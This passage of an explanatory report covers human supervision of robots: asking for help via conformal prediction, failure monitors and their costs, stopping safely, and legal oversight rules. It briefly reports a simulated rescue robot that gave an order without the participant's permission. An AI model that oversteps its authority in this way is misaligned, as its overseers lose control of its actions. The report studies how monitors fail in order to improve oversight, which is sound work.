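| Van hides part of the road | Cross 0.45, wait 0.40, other crossing 0.15 | Cross, wait | Asks which |
| Roadworks | Four options at 0.25 each | None | Asks what to do |

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains why this works. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores. So there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest old score, in which case the robot keeps the right action among its options.

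This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. Ren and colleagues also tried a language model biased towards certain answer letters. In a test without the physical robot, it still reached the target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. A worse model takes more of the operator's time rather than making more mistakes.

The table shows how KnowNo did on two physical robots given deliberately ambiguous tasks. In the kitchen, for example, someone might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one.

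| | Arm sorting toy food | Mobile robot in a kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Chose the right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
| Asked for help | In 92% of trials | In 67% of trials |
| Completed the task without any help | 38% | 51% |

Asking for help roughly doubled success in the first task and raised it by half in the second. But the kitchen robot missed its target because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and the robot sometimes failed to carry out a good one. It also asked for help very often, though less than a simpler rule with the same planning accuracy, which asked in 81% of trials. A robotaxi company whose cars asked at either rate would need far more remote staff.

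### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee, like a record of faultless crossings, covers only new cases that resemble the old ones. A robot whose 99 cases all come from dry days may drop the right option much more often in the rain, and it will not necessarily ask for help more often.

Including rain in the old cases does not guarantee 90% in the rain, because the 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose it rains in a tenth of the old and new cases. The robot could keep the right option 98% of the time on dry days and only 18% of the time in the rain, and still average 90%. To get a separate guarantee for rain, the maker has to collect enough rainy cases and calculate a separate threshold from them.

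The threshold also depends on which past cases happen to be selected. With 99 cases, about nine in ten thresholds will give a true success rate between roughly 85% and 94%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, which gave them 99% confidence of reaching the target with their particular set of cases.

A robot can invalidate its own safety guarantee by moving. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that pedestrians react to a robot, so a new route changes how they walk, and a safety margin calculated from their earlier movements may no longer be wide enough. The paper's method simulates how people would respond to each planned route and recalculates the margin. The new margin is reliable only if the simulated people behave like real ones.

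The person who answers can also be wrong. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that she always picks the right option if the robot offers it, but people can get even a yes-or-no question wrong, as the remote assistant did by answering "No" about the school bus in Austin. Little is known about how people choose from such lists. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on whether the list contains the right answer, although a person may decide better with a shorter list that contains it slightly less often.

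### Asking a question or asking for a correction

An operator can settle which bowl the robot should take with one word, but that does not help if the robot cannot grasp either of them. Later work has tried to separate these cases. (It has also applied the method to other problems. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025), for instance, uses it to decide when a robot should ask which room it is in.)

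In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot chooses among movements instead of written plans. Its learned policy proposes ten possible movements. A second network predicts what the cameras would see after each, one language model describes these predictions in words, and another compares the descriptions with the instruction. The options also include "none of the above". If a movement is the only option that passes the conformal threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks a person to take the controls and correct a movement, and engineers then train the policy on the correction.

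When a real robot arm that could ask for help put a cup into one of two bins, people steered it for 6% of the movement steps. They steered for 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and for 16% when the robot used a different rule, asking for help when several copies of its policy disagreed. In a harder task, fitting a table leg into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The small gap between the first two methods understates the benefit of the first, because the figures exclude the effort of watching, and a robot that asks for help does not need constant watching.

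The gains in success are less certain. Clarifying questions raised the success rate for ambiguous instructions by about 15 percentage points, or three trials out of 20. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what would happen. If the second network predicts that the cup will land upright but it tips over, the robot can choose the wrong action with high confidence and not ask a question.

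Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the threshold after each round of training, because the corrected policy produces different movements. Each recalibration needs new cases that a person has labelled.

### Alarms for a failing policy

A robot can also start a task well and go wrong halfway through. A runtime monitor is software that calculates a warning score while the robot moves and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A good monitor catches most failures, interrupts few attempts that would have succeeded, and warns early. *Progress Probes* (2026) defines a measure for each of the last two qualities, the false-positive rate and the mean detection time on failed attempts. Lowering the threshold usually brings earlier alarms but more false ones.

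*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals to detect when a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model is failing. The first compares the numbers in the network's last internal layer with those it produced on its training data. A large difference suggests that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, even if it still moves smoothly. The second compares each new plan with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out. If the two keep conflicting, the robot is probably in trouble. The monitor raises an alarm when either signal passes its threshold, and it needs no examples of failure.

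They tested it on six tasks with real robots, with about 80 attempts for each policy. They summarised accuracy over all possible thresholds as a single score, where 1 is perfect. The combined monitor scored 1.00 for one model in a toy kitchen but only 0.63 for another that handled cups. The better signal varied by task. With the first model, contradictory plans were the better warning in the cup task (0.97 against 0.78), and unfamiliar internal numbers were better when the robot used a drawer (0.90 against 0.83). These scores help engineers choose a monitor, but an operator also needs to know how many failures it misses and how often it interrupts her at the threshold she will use.

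*SAFE* (2025) reports that its monitors could raise an alarm early in an attempt, potentially before the point in the recording where a person judged that the robot had failed or needed help.

High accuracy can be misleading, however. In simulated tests, failed attempts often run until a time limit while successful ones end early, so a monitor can score well just by reacting to long attempts. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports that counting steps alone perfectly separated failures from successes in its data. When the evaluation covered only the early part of each attempt, one monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

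### When an alarm is worth acting on

*RESCUE* also examines whether anyone should act on the alarms. The researchers saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm at many points during each attempt. They could then return to any saved point and compare the result of carrying on with the result of trying something else.

One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had not moved much for a while. With one vision-language-action model, it caught 87.9% of failures and interrupted 7.25% of successful attempts. With another, it caught 51.9% and interrupted 7.04%. Acting on the alarms would have made things worse with the first model, even though the monitor caught most of its failures. The table shows why, using the published averages for 1,000 attempts, of which about 137 would fail. Its unit is one reset, which means stopping the robot and setting up the task again. A typical successful attempt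 counts as a tenth of a reset.

| | Attempts | Effect of each stop | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped early | 121 | Saves 0.09 | Saves 11 |
| Successes stopped needlessly | 63 | Costs 1.24 | Costs 78 |

Stopping an attempt that was going to fail saved only the time left in it, whereas stopping one that would have succeeded meant a reset and a new attempt. The monitor would have lost time overall if it had interrupted more than about nine successes in 863, or 1.01%. Even if it had recognised every failure at the start, the highest false-alarm rate that avoided a net loss of time would have been only about 3%.

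Many alarms also came too late. On average, this monitor raised the alarm on failed attempts at step 133 of 220. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues called an attempt recoverable while its estimated chance of success was at least 50%. Only 14 of the first model's 66 failures were recoverable if the robot carried on, and half of those were no longer recoverable after step 44. When the arm instead followed a fixed routine of freezing, lowering and releasing anything it was holding, and moving back before trying again, 33 of the 66 were recoverable, typically until about step 64. But with a deliberately weakened version of the same model, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51. The value of an alarm therefore depends on how the robot responds to it, and a fixed response can make recovery less likely.

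Monitors, like conformal prediction, are less reliable in new situations. Another monitor in the study, modelled on *SAFE*, was set to interrupt 5% of successful attempts, but on new tasks it interrupted 26.5% of them.

Monitors could still be useful where failures cause damage or injury. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, and nobody was hurt. If each of the 121 failures had also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm had come before the damage, stopping the robots would have saved 132 resets and added 78. When a robot works near people, early alarms could justify many interruptions. The study also tested automatic responses rather than human ones. An operator who needs several seconds to understand an alarm would need it even earlier, and may respond more slowly after enough false alarms.

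### Movement that shows where a robot is going

A pedestrian has no screen, so he must judge a robot by how it moves. Researchers call a movement predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the movement. The two can conflict. If our delivery robot has to pass a pedestrian on the left, the shortest path may bring it nearly straight at him before it turns. A legible path would swing left early, which takes slightly longer but lets him see which side is free.

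In *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, Walker (2025) treats such signals as a layer that designers can add without reprogramming the task. One of his methods models what people infer from a robot's motion and gives the designer a single setting to balance expressive movement against task performance. He also warns that badly designed signals can be worse than none, because poorly timed alerts can distract people and make the robot a hazard.

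People can also take advantage of a robot that is easy to predict. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, studied cars that repeatedly had to merge in front of the same driver. If a car always gives way, the driver learns not to let it in. Earlier controllers prevented this by behaving unpredictably, but that reduced trust and safety margins. BAIT estimates how assertive the driver thinks the car is and chooses movements that keep the driver willing to yield without being too surprising. In a user study, it merged about as well as the unpredictable controllers, and participants trusted it significantly more. The team also ran it on real vehicles.

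Readable motion, like a plan on a screen, does not show what the robot has failed to detect. It is also harder to add to a learned policy that plans only a short movement at a time, because the software may not contain a destination for the motion to show.

### Stopping without making things worse

An operator does not need to understand a robot's policy to press a stop button, but somebody has to decide beforehand what the robot will do when she presses it. Machine-safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop. The simplest cuts power to the motors immediately. The second is a controlled stop, in which the motors bring the machine to rest and then lose power. The third is also controlled, but the motors stay powered so that the machine can hold its position.

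Cutting the power to a wheeled robot on flat ground is usually safe if its brakes engage without electricity. A walking robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power it will probably fall, and it may land on the person who just pressed the button on its back.

A robot that holds a load has a similar problem, because its arm may sag, or its suction cup or electromagnet may release the load. An object that falls from 1.2 metres reaches the floor in half a second, at nearly 5 metres a second. Brakes that lock the joints keep the arm from sagging, but they can also trap a person's hand between the arm and a wall.

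A safe state, in engineering, is a condition in which a robot can remain without causing harm. A four-legged robot can lower its body to the ground and switch off. A humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil has to put it down first. A delivery robot is in a safe state when stopped on the pavement but not when stopped in the road. A single button therefore cannot trigger the same action everywhere, and the robot may need one routine that stops it immediately if a hand is being crushed and a slower one for everything else.

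The slower routine should not rely on the policy that may be failing. This is hard for a walking robot that uses a neural network to balance, because it needs that network to sit down safely. Makers can reduce the danger with a separate, simpler controller for sitting down, or with joints that give way slowly when they lose power.

A robot also has to stop early enough. A common way to calculate the safe distance assumes that a person may move towards the robot at a constant speed. If the person moves at 2 metres a second and the arm needs half a second to stop, it has to begin stopping while they are at least a metre away. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) instead uses cameras and conformal prediction to estimate where each part of the person's body could be. On recorded human movements, the zones the robot had to keep clear were 7.6 times smaller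 by median volume than those from the constant-speed calculation. The estimated probability of a dangerous failure still stayed below one in a million per hour, assuming that somebody was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. Smaller zones should mean fewer needless stops. But the estimate is reliable only for people who move like those in the recordings, and someone who trips or uses a wheelchair may not.

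### Changing how much the robot does

An operator can limit what a policy may do even if she cannot judge the policy itself. She can lower the robot's top speed, keep it off certain roads, or require her approval for each crossing. Ordinary software can enforce these limits outside the network, so nobody has to know why the policy commanded a higher speed.

The limits can change during the day. The machine can change how much it does (adaptive automation), for example by taking over a task when the operator seems overloaded, or the person can make the change (adaptable automation). *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared automation that changes with fixed automation or manual control. The effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour automation that changes.

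| Outcome | Approximate average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than for the other outcomes |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

An effect of 0.50 means that the average person with changing automation had a lower workload than about 69% of the people without it. This is a medium effect by the usual convention, although Johnson calls it large. The safety result is indirect because the studies mostly measured situation awareness and responses to simulated failures rather than accidents.

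The effect of a change in automation seems to depend on what triggers it. Effects were strongest when the automation responded to the operator's condition, such as signs of high workload. They were weakest and least consistent when it took over after she performed badly, perhaps because she felt it was correcting her. Johnson recommends that the system show why it is changing and let the operator override it quickly.

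We cannot tell from the averages who should decide when to change the level of automation, because the synthesis includes both adaptive systems, where the machine decides, and adaptable ones, where the person does. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies and found that systems tended to perform better in normal conditions when the machine decided, but people had better situation awareness and more trust when they decided themselves. This fits the Army finding that voluntary handoffs improved awareness and trust. But people may notice too late that they need help, or be too busy to ask for it. A reasonable compromise is for the machine to suggest a change and the person to accept or refuse it, with the machine acting on its own only when a danger leaves no time to ask.

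### A robot that offers to give up authority

Control over the degree of automation might also help restore trust after a robot has misused its autonomy. Researchers call a machine's attempts to restore trust "trust repair". Most have studied verbal repairs, such as apologies, explanations and promises, which don't require the machine to give anything up. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether a promise works better if the machine also gives up some authority.

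Thirty people each led a simulated search-and-rescue mission with two software robots. RescueBot explored by itself, and HelperBot followed orders. RescueBot was supposed to ask the participant before using HelperBot, but after about four minutes it gave HelperBot an order without asking. It then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and these participants got a new button to forbid it from working with HelperBot.

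| Mean trust score | Before the violation | After the violation | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Promise and less authority | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust did not recover in either group. It fell further in the group that received more control, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Six of the 15 people who had the button never pressed it. Eight of the nine who pressed it later allowed the two robots to work together again.

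However, the experiment is a weak test of the idea. Some participants hardly minded the violation, and one wrote that the robots had acted entirely on his or her decisions. The simulation also slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to more than a second, and several participants complained about slow robots or said they lost track of messages in the chat. Their trust may have fallen for these reasons, regardless of what RescueBot promised. A robot that asks more often also gives a busy leader more to read.

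If the robot is still likely to disobey, the button is useful regardless of its effect on trust, because it can prevent the next unauthorised order. A maker that has fixed the fault could restore the robot's authority gradually as the robot builds a new record, which would give the operator better evidence than a promise.

### Practising on failures

All these methods leave some failures to the operator, so Bainbridge's advice to practise regularly applies to her too. If a robot fails once in 10,000 trips and she supervises ten robots that each make 20 trips a day, she will see a failure about once every 50 working days, but she can practise on ten in a morning in a simulator.

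A supervisor also needs to practise with robots that behave oddly but have no fault. The novices who supervised the tunnel robot often stepped in because it had paused or come close to a wall. If most of the odd behaviour in a supervisor's training came from faults, she might learn to stop every robot that pauses. Her trainers should therefore include many harmless pauses and tell her how rare real faults are.

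Training can also get operators to try controls they would otherwise ignore. Saghafian and colleagues report that people who can choose the level of automation tend to change it as little as possible, and so never form a full picture of how the system behaves. An operator who has already practised switching a robot to a lower level of automation, stopping it with a load in its gripper and restarting it will face fewer surprises when she has to do so during real work.

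We know little about how long the benefits of such practice last. None of the studies in Johnson's synthesis measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two had people do the task by hand after using changing automation. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found slightly worse manual performance.

Recordings of real failures would be good material for training people, but somebody has to find the important moments in them. Walker developed methods that condense long recordings from a mobile robot and an industrial picking machine into short summaries, and his user studies suggest that the summaries help people find and diagnose faults. Both machines followed programs with explicit steps that a summary can refer to, which a learned policy lacks. After retraining a learned policy, its maker would also have to discover any new kinds of failure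 before training people to handle them.

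## When does having a person in charge count as human control?

A trained operator who gets an early alarm and can stop her robot safely can often prevent harm. But a company can also claim human control when it has only given an untrained person ten screens to watch and a stop button. To distinguish the two, we have to ask what a supervisor must know and be able to do.

Diplomats and campaigners raised this question about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. Many agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had worked out in detail what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for such control, which also apply to driverless cars and other robots.

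### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their proposal on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A woman with a severe fear of open spaces may see an injured man in the street, know that she should help, and still be unable to go out. The process that keeps her indoors is her own, but it does not respond well enough to her reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory by treating a robot and the people around it as a single process.

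The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. A delivery robot should stop for the cyclist in front of it, and it should also be disposed to stop if she came from the other side or were pushing her bicycle. Good results alone do not prove that a system meets this condition. One program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. A robot could similarly avoid cyclists all summer only because it reacts to their bright jackets.

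The reasons a system tracks can come from people other than its operator. A driverless car can track the traffic rules that legislators made, even if its passenger wants to go faster. Engineers can make tracking easier by changing the surroundings, for example by giving driverless cars their own lanes. How reliably a system must respond to these reasons depends on its purpose, and the philosophers do not specify a number.

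The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. For example, the programmers of a weapon may know its limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody then meets both parts of the condition, even without any intent to misuse the weapon.

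Tracing apparently does not require anyone to explain each of a robot's movements. A manager might know from tests that a robot often fails to detect cyclists at dusk, and keep it indoors then, without knowing how its learned policy works. But she would need new test results after each retraining.

The conditions can also be met when nobody is watching. Some scholars argue that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think commanders keep enough control if they follow proper procedures when planning the operation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough for procedures to be enough.

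A person with meaningful control can still act badly. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control over it, and she is culpable because of that control.

### A stop button without a warning

Suppose an operator supervises ten delivery robots and has a stop button for each. She gets no alarm when something is wrong, and her screens show no explanation of what the robots do. One robot is about to hit a cyclist it has not detected.

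Tracking here requires the operator's beliefs to follow the facts and the robot's behaviour to follow her reasons. The button meets the second requirement, because the robot stops whenever she presses it. But if she looks at one screen at a time, she has a one in ten chance of looking at the right one. Even if she then noticed the problem, diagnosed it and chose well in 73% of cases, as in the earlier example, she would prevent only about 7% of such collisions.

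She also does not satisfy the tracing condition. She probably realises that people will hold her responsible for a collision, but she does not know what the robot can and cannot detect. An engineer may know this but assume that the operator will deal with it. The company then has no one who both understands the robot and is in charge of it.

An early alarm would help with tracking, at least for the failures it detects. Training and test results would help with tracing. Alternatively, the company could give responsibility to a manager who knows the robot's limits and can keep it off the road. Tracing would then depend on the manager, and the operator would matter mainly because they might be able to stop the robot.

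Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. This duty is sensible for a pilot who can refuse to fly, but an operator who could lose her job by refusing a shift is much less able to act on what she finds.

Researchers have started to measure whether people have this kind of control. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, developed a method for doing so in firefighting teams of people and artificial agents. The method combines objective and subjective signs of tracing with people's own reasons for the outcome. When Verhagen used it to study morally sensitive decisions in a simulation, people preferred being more involved to giving the agent more autonomy. They also took more moral responsibility when the agent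 explained the possible consequences. Taking more responsibility is useful if people can act on the explanation, but otherwise it may only make them feel worse about an accident they could not have prevented.

### The operator as a crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest a machine can absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The public then continues to think the technology is sound and pays less attention to the people who designed and managed it.

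One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in one important tank, and the indirect measure stayed high, so the operators concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although the managers had left a recurring blockage unrepaired for weeks and the control room gave the operators wrong information.

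The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how a machine can mislead a pilot who has full authority. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, so the aircraft stalled. Its nose was soon so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

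Certification can strengthen the tendency to blame the pilot. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under the standards if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure counts only as human error. Yet decades of research suggest that people manage sudden handoffs badly.

Elish relies on a few famous accidents and mostly American press coverage, so we cannot tell how often operators receive an unfair share of the blame. The operators in these cases also made mistakes, as did the operator in Tempe, who streamed television against company rules. Prosecutors charged her but did not charge Uber.

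Elish discusses a counterexample in which the operators escaped most of the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technicians that it had delivered no radiation. The press blamed the computer. By then, investigators had spent months on the case and found the manufacturer at fault, and the technicians had had no way to notice the error themselves.

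This suggests that people most readily blame operators who seem to have had a chance to act. If so, a stop button without a warning could leave an operator worse off than having no button, because it would make a collision look like her failure while giving her little more power to prevent it.

### Why name a supervisor anyway?

Somebody should answer for a robot even though there is a danger of blaming that person unfairly. If nobody is responsible, the engineer, the operator and the manager can each assume that somebody else has checked the brakes. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think tracing should not only help find who is to blame for an accident but also ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent it.

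People may need this motivation more as robots become more capable, because the robot's help made people feel less responsible in Woźniak's humanoid experiment. A clearly assigned role could counteract that effect.

But holding people responsible cannot keep them attentive for hours. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention applied even to highly motivated people, so the threat of punishment is unlikely to keep an operator attentive through an eight-hour shift. A company can gain more by also naming someone who decides on staffing, testing and where the robots may go. That person has time to think and can fix problems that the operator can only react to. The operator should answer for what she could reasonably have noticed and done.

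A more radical reply is that a reliable machine may be safer if people leave it alone. Automation has made flying much safer overall, as Elish acknowledges, and some of its protections prevent pilots from making dangerous moves. The Austin robotaxi had stopped correctly for the school bus before a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer.

A supervisor improves safety only if she prevents more accidents than she causes. Suppose a robot would cause an accident on one crossing in 10,000, and its supervisor prevents half of these accidents, or one per 20,000 crossings. If her own mistaken interventions cause accidents more often than that, the robot is safer without her. If the robot becomes ten times as reliable and she still prevents half of its accidents, she improves safety only if she causes fewer than one accident per 200,000 crossings.

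This is a good argument against letting people overrule a machine casually, but only when the machine's reliability is well established. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 faultless crossings in similar conditions. The argument also doesn't count against human control in general, because people who decide where a robot may go, test it and withdraw it when it fails can satisfy both conditions without steering it through traffic.

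### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains one of the most detailed legal descriptions of oversight. Article 14 applies to systems the law classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent appropriate, the people assigned to this task must be able to

- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour,
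- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output,
- interpret that output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or override what it produces,
- intervene, or stop the system in a way that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The operator who has only a stop button would not meet this standard. She may have the authority to stop the robot, but nobody has given her the means to understand its limits or detect its faults. Article 14 therefore covers much of the understanding that tracing requires, but it does not require an explanation of every movement.

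Article 14's requirement that people stay aware of over-reliance is probably its weakest part. An operator who knows about this risk may still see nothing on her screen to show that the robot has missed a cyclist. The article also sets no maximum number of robots per person and no minimum warning time, although both strongly affect whether she can intervene.

### How the Omnibus changed the rules for robots

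These duties do not apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses that the Act lists separately, such as some in policing and employment, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The duties will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028.

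For robots, a change to the Act's scope matters more than the delay. The Act applies its high-risk duties directly to regulated products on one list, but leaves those on a second list mainly to the laws of their own sector. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* reports that the Omnibus moved machinery to the second list, which already included cars and aircraft. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 14 is not among the articles that still apply directly to products on that list.

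The requirements could return through secondary legislation. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission can use it to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. These are intended to apply by August 2028. Until the Commission writes them, we cannot know whether they will preserve everything in Article 14, such as its provision on awareness of over-reliance.

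### Supervising mobile machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, has rules for autonomous mobile machines. These machines, such as robotic carriers in a warehouse, can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, they must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and give a few commands.

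The supervisor may use the supervisory function only to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position and into a safe state. She must be able to see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through something like a camera. The information she receives must give her a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert her to present or approaching dangers that require her to intervene. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

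This is stricter about warnings than Article 14. It would not allow a machine whose supervisor had a stop button but no alerts. But a robot cannot alert its supervisor to a cyclist it has overlooked, so the requirement that she can see the area around the robot also matters.

These supervisory rules mostly concern what the machine is doing and whether it is in danger of causing harm. Under another part of the regulation, machines whose behaviour can evolve through learning should also, where relevant, communicate what they are going to do and why, in a form the operator can understand. The maker would still have to test whether the stated reason is the real one.

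The regulation also requires makers to enable recording of the software's safety-related decisions and to keep the records for a year. These records help with tracing only after an accident.

### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

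This does not require a person to approve every attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a system that intercepts missiles within seconds cannot wait for lengthy deliberation. But if nobody defines "appropriate", it is difficult to show that a commander exercised too little judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for repeating the phrase from its 2012 version without clarifying it.

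In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation it detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the commander's decision to attack the formation also covers searching for each tank. The directive requires a weapon to stop or request further input if it cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area, but the drones may still be able to attack the scattered tanks within both limits.

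The directive's detailed requirements are more demanding than its best-known phrase. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, give transparent feedback on the system's status and include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use, though exceptions include some defensive systems that an operator supervises.

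An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms or intended surroundings take it outside what the officials approved. This helps guard against software updates that change a weapon after its approval.

This text may be replaced, or may already have been, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days in June 2026, followed by yearly reviews. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee endorsed a draft law the same month that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft would write the standard into law, but the quoted wording does not make it more precise.

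In its revised targeting principles, the US military foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If soldiers do end up monitoring actions instead of initiating them, they will have the same difficulty as other supervisors in noticing a rare failure in time, with much higher stakes.

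### Understanding or authority?

The table compares these rules with the long-standing US aviation rule on pilots, which Elish also discusses.

| Rule | What the person must be able to understand | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's capabilities, limits and output, and the danger of over-reliance | Override it or stop it safely |
| Machinery Regulation, supervisory function | What the machine is doing, and which dangers require intervention | Stop it, start it or move it to safety |
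| US weapons directive | How to operate the system and what its status is; relevant staff must be able to explain the technology | Exercise "appropriate" judgment, and turn functions off |
| US rule on the pilot in command | Nothing in the rule itself | Exercise final authority over the aircraft |

The pilot rule is the clearest example of a rule that gives people authority over a machine without requiring them to understand it. Other rules require pilots to train and hold a licence, but pilots can learn only what the manufacturer tells them. The crew of the first 737 MAX to crash had final authority over the aircraft, but they had never heard of one of its functions.

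Of the three rules, Article 14 requires the broadest understanding from the supervisor herself. The Machinery Regulation requires a narrower understanding, which may be more useful in the few seconds before a collision. Under the US directive, different people can understand different parts of the system, so an operator may know the controls while an engineer knows the software's weaknesses.

None of the four clearly requires the person who understands the machine to also answer for it. The pilot rule makes one person answerable without specifying what she must know. The two European rules specify what a supervisor must be able to know, but make no particular person answerable for the outcome. A company could comply with either kind of rule and still have the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, unless it gives both the knowledge and the responsibility to someone with the power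 to keep the robot off the road.
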